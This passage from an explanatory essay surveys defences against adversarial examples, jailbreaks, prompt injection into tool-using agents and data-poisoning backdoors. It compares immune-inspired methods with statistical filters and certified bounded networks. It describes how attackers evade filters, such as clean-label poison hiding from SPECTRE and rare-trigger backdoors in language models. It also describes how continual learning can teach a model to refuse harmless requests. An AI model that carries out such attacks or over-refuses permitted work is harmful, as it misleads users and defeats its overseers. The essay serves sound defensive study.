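Every class starts with the same number of candidates, which keeps the wrong class from being chosen just because it supplies most of the input's nearest neighbours. The table compares RAILS with an adversarially trained network and an earlier nearest-neighbour method on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value.

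| Attack | RAILS | Nearest-neighbour method | Network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 86.6% | 87.3% |
| Repeated gradient steps | 52.0% | 41.7% | 32.6% |
| AutoAttack | 52.8% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| Attack on the nearest-neighbour search | 45.5% | 37.8% | 34.2% |

RAILS made more errors on ordinary images but fewer under every attack. AutoAttack, the set of attacks that RobustBench uses, should do at least as much damage as plain gradient steps, yet RAILS did slightly better against AutoAttack. This suggests that the standard attacks missed some of the defence's weaknesses, so the results may overstate its robustness.

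The last row of the table is the closest to a test by an informed attacker. It uses a method from *ASK* (2021), which developed attacks on networks that classify by nearest neighbours, and it lowered the accuracy of RAILS by a further 6.5 percentage points. The attack targets the first step of RAILS but not the random changes or the vote, so an attack designed against the whole system might lower accuracy even more.

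The immune part of the design also contributes less than the comparison suggests. In a separate test using one layer of the network, removing the evolutionary steps lowered accuracy under attack from 59.2% to 55.7%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from comparing the input with examples of every class. Wang and colleagues also tested a form of immune memory by adding 3,000 generated images to the training data. On 1,000 attacked images of digits, this raised the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour method from 68.3% to 70.6%, a gain of 23 images.

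To support the analogy, the team compared RAILS with mouse B cells grown in a dish. In both systems, the estimated match to the antigen rose, fell and rose again. This is weak evidence that RAILS works like an immune system, because the cell curve is based on five measurements over ten days and many processes could produce a similar shape. As a defence, RAILS falls well short of the best adversarially trained models of 2024, which reach about 75% accuracy against changes of the same size, although those models are larger.

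### Immune memory for language models

More recent systems borrow the idea of immune memory to protect language models. *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection* (Leng, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) describes a system for recognising jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse. The system compares a model's internal response to a new prompt with stored responses to earlier attacks and harmless requests. Two further language-model agents then draft and check a reply, and the system adds the result to its memory.

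The abstract reports 98% accuracy, but the average scores for the five models in the main test range from 0.74 to 0.94. Detection was especially poor for requests translated into Zulu, at 19% for two of the models. The evidence that memory helps is mixed. On Llama 2, removing the comparison with stored responses made detection worse for four kinds of attack and better for two. The average detection rate was about 70% with the comparison and 71% without it. Leng and colleagues generated the attacks against the underlying models, not the detector, so the experiment does not show what an informed attacker could do.

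*AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger demonstration of learning from attacks. Its system protects agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. It defends them against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The system keeps a library of "antibodies", each of which describes the goal of one kind of attack, how it appears and how it relates to the user's task. Each antibody also lists exceptions and a response, such as asking the user before sending a document. When the user reports a missed attack, the system writes a new antibody without names or addresses, so that the antibody applies to similar attacks. When the user reports a false alarm, the system narrows the antibody that caused it.

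Starting with an empty library, the system let through 35.0% of the first five attacks, averaged over three benchmarks. Over the first 80 attacks it let through 6.1%, and by then the library held an average of only 2.44 antibodies. One benchmark pairs permitted requests with similar forbidden ones. On that benchmark, the attack success rate rose from 2.5% to 100% when the system stored the exact wording of attacks instead of general descriptions.

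However, the library is small partly because of the tests. On the benchmark just mentioned, the 80 attacks on each agent came from only two families. Attacks on the finance agent, for instance, all involved either an unfamiliar payee or an unusually large payment, so two good descriptions could cover them all. The attacks came from fixed benchmarks and did not adapt to the library. On the hardest benchmark, with one of the four models, 12% of the last 50 attacks still succeeded. An attacker who knew the design could look for a new family of attacks or try to corrupt the memory, which is one reason Weng and colleagues check every update before storing it.

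### Statistical filters against poisoned data

Statisticians' filters are a natural defence against data poisoning, because the theory behind them already assumes that an opponent has replaced part of the data. In 2019 Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues extended their filtering algorithm from estimating a mean to training a model. An example affects training only through its gradient, the change it would make to the model's parameters, so their method, Sever, trains a model, applies the filter to the examples' gradients, and trains again on the examples that remain.

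The team tested Sever on two datasets with planted errors. The baselines are other ways of removing suspicious examples.

| Task and share of corrupted data | Error with clean data | Error with Sever | Error with the baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam detection, 1% | 3% | 7.4% | 13.4–20.5% |
| Drug design, 10% (mean squared error) | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.51–2.33 |

Sever also has a theorem showing that, if the clean gradients do not vary too much, the average gradient on the clean data ends up small, of the order of √ε, whatever an attacker who knows the algorithm does with a fraction ε of the data. A small gradient generally means that training has nearly reached the best solution for simple models such as those in the experiments, but training a neural network can settle in a poor solution where the gradient is also small.

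SPECTRE, a method that Jonathan Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, defends image classifiers against backdoors. It searches each class for a group of images whose internal features in the network stand out. Suppose the clean images' features have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and 5% of the images are poisoned and lie 5 units away in the second direction. The poison raises the variance there from 1 to about 2.2. A filter that checks the direction with the largest variance would still check the first one and miss the poisoned images.

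SPECTRE first rescales the features so that clean images would have a variance of 1 in every direction, which makes the 2.2 stand out. This requires a robust estimate of the clean variance, because an ordinary estimate would include the poisoned images, and rescaling by it would set both variances to 1 and hide the attack. In tests on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed backdoors that earlier filters had missed.

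An attacker who knows about such filters can design the poison to blend in. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues added a second group of images that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. The network then had to rely on the trigger together with other features, and the poisoned images no longer formed a separate cluster. Their backdoors evaded several filters based on internal features, including SPECTRE. The statistical theory does not guarantee that poisoned examples will look unusual in a network's features.

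The 250 poisoned documents that planted backdoors in language models are even harder to filter out. They made up only about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, so they would have to lie nearly 800 standard deviations from the centre in some direction to double the variance in that direction. A variance filter would need to find a much smaller set of documents in which the poison was more concentrated. In image classification, the labels provide such sets, but text from the web has no equivalent labels. The case for statistical filters is therefore stronger for attacks that need a noticeable share of the data than for rare triggers.

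### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Methods from control theory can bound how much an attacker can change a network's output. The simplest bound is the product of each layer's largest amplification, much as the small-gain condition multiplies gains around a loop. This can greatly overestimate the true amplification. Suppose the first layer multiplies two signals by 2 and 0.1, and the second multiplies them by 0.1 and 2. The product of the largest factors is 4, but each signal passes through one large factor and one small one, so the true amplification is at most 0.2. A certificate based on the simple bound would have a radius 20 times smaller than necessary.

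In 2019 Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues reduced this waste with a technique from robust control. Control engineers often know only that a component's output changes by between zero and one times the change in its input, as with an actuator that has a limited range. Most functions that artificial neurons apply have the same property. Fazlyab and colleagues combined this property with the network's weights in an optimisation problem whose solution gives an upper limit on the whole network's sensitivity. Patricia Pauli and colleagues later found a counterexample showing that the tightest version of the method does not always give a valid limit, but the looser versions still hold.

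Other researchers have built the limit into the network's design. In 2023 Alexandre Araujo and colleagues derived layers that satisfy such a condition whatever their trained parameter values. Their largest network classified about 73% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. It certified about 66% against changes with a Euclidean length of 0.14, and about half against changes three times as long. LipNeXt, the 2026 method that certifies images without sampling, has extended bounded networks to more than a billion parameters.

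Within their radius, these certificates hold even against attackers who know the whole design, which is not true of any of the immune-inspired defences. The network's weights are also known exactly, whereas an engineer's model of an aircraft is always an approximation. However, the limits usually reduce accuracy, and the certificates apply only to the measure of distance used in the proof. They are most useful where a small numerical change is a realistic threat, as with sensor readings.

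### Where the comparisons break down

Immune systems evolved under conditions that most AI systems do not share. A species can survive the loss of many individuals, and those individuals differ. Schrom and colleagues point out that this variety makes it hard for an attacker to predict which defences it will meet. A company usually runs many identical copies of one model. If each of an attacker's attempts has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of working, 10,000 attempts on one copy give the attacker a 63% chance of finding a successful attack, which may then work on every other copy.

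Training several different models would provide some variety, but probably less than genes provide, because adversarial examples made for one model often fool others. Giving each user a separate memory, as in AgentAntibody, also adds variety. An advantage of identical copies is that a developer can send the same repair to all of them within hours, while a useful mutation takes generations to spread.

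Immune systems also keep learning during an infection, whereas most models keep the same weights until the developer releases a new version. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a system that updates its model during use. When its detector finds a jailbreak, the system pairs the prompt with a refusal and trains the model further on that pair.

When a model keeps learning from the attacks it detects in use, even a low rate of false alarms can become a serious problem. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 jailbreaks a day, and its detector catches every jailbreak but also flags 1% of the harmless requests. Of the 10,100 examples it stores, 10,000 would teach the model to refuse harmless requests. This would resemble an autoimmune disease. Immune systems limit that danger with regulatory cells and other checks, so a model that copies their ability to learn needs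 some form of restraint too. Attackers can also poison the training data after release by sending prompts designed to teach the model the wrong lesson.

The methods of control theory are harder to apply to language. An aircraft designer can write equations for how the aircraft moves and measure a deviation in degrees. Text has no agreed measure of how far apart two inputs are. "Take the tablets with food" and "Take the tablets without food" differ by one word but give opposite instructions, while two sentences with no words in common can mean the same thing.

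Researchers can measure distance between a model's internal representations, as RAILS and the jailbreak detector do. But this distance depends on the model under attack, and an attacker can search for a harmful prompt whose representation lies close to those of harmless ones. A limit on sensitivity still holds mathematically for the numbers that represent a text, but it does not show that all texts within the radius should get the same response.

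### Taking apart a trained network

Machine learning researchers may also be able to use biology's methods of investigation. *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an opinion article in The Transmitter, argues that neuroscience could help by revealing how brains resist adversarial examples and by providing ways to inspect artificial networks. The article acknowledges that nobody yet knows why people resist these examples so well.

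Neurons in the cortex respond differently each time an animal receives the same stimulus, and these variations are correlated between neurons. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an artificial network. The team measured how altering images changes the network's activity, then added noise with the same correlations as those changes, which made the network more robust. The correlations helped most with natural changes to images, but those learned from one kind of natural change worked poorly for others. Correlations learned from adversarial attacks carried over better to other attacks.

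Reverse engineering a trained network resembles reverse engineering a cell in that nobody wrote down what each part is for. But the network is much easier to observe, because a researcher can read every weight, record all the activity and repeat an experiment exactly on a copy. The researcher also knows what the training rewarded, whereas a biologist has to infer what evolution favoured. Still, Jonas and Kording's study of a microprocessor showed that complete data are not enough to explain how a system works.

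Neural networks can also compensate for missing parts. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues switched off individual attention layers in a language model. These layers combine information from different words, and when one was switched off, other layers often made up for part of the loss. A researcher who removes one part and sees little change may therefore underestimate its normal role, just as an immunologist might underestimate the antibody IgA after studying healthy people who lack it.

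The same year, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a full explanation is possible for a small network. They trained it to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, and found that it treats the numbers as angles and adds them with trigonometric identities. To check this, they removed the frequencies that their explanation required, and the network failed, while removing the other frequencies did no harm. As in the work on chemotaxis, the explanation was precise enough that an experiment could have refuted it.

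The task was unusually favourable because it has an exact mathematical solution to compare with the network's. No such formula exists for recognising a cow or refusing a harmful request. A partial explanation can still support a test of robustness. For example, a researcher who thinks that a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them can change only the background and check whether the label changes.
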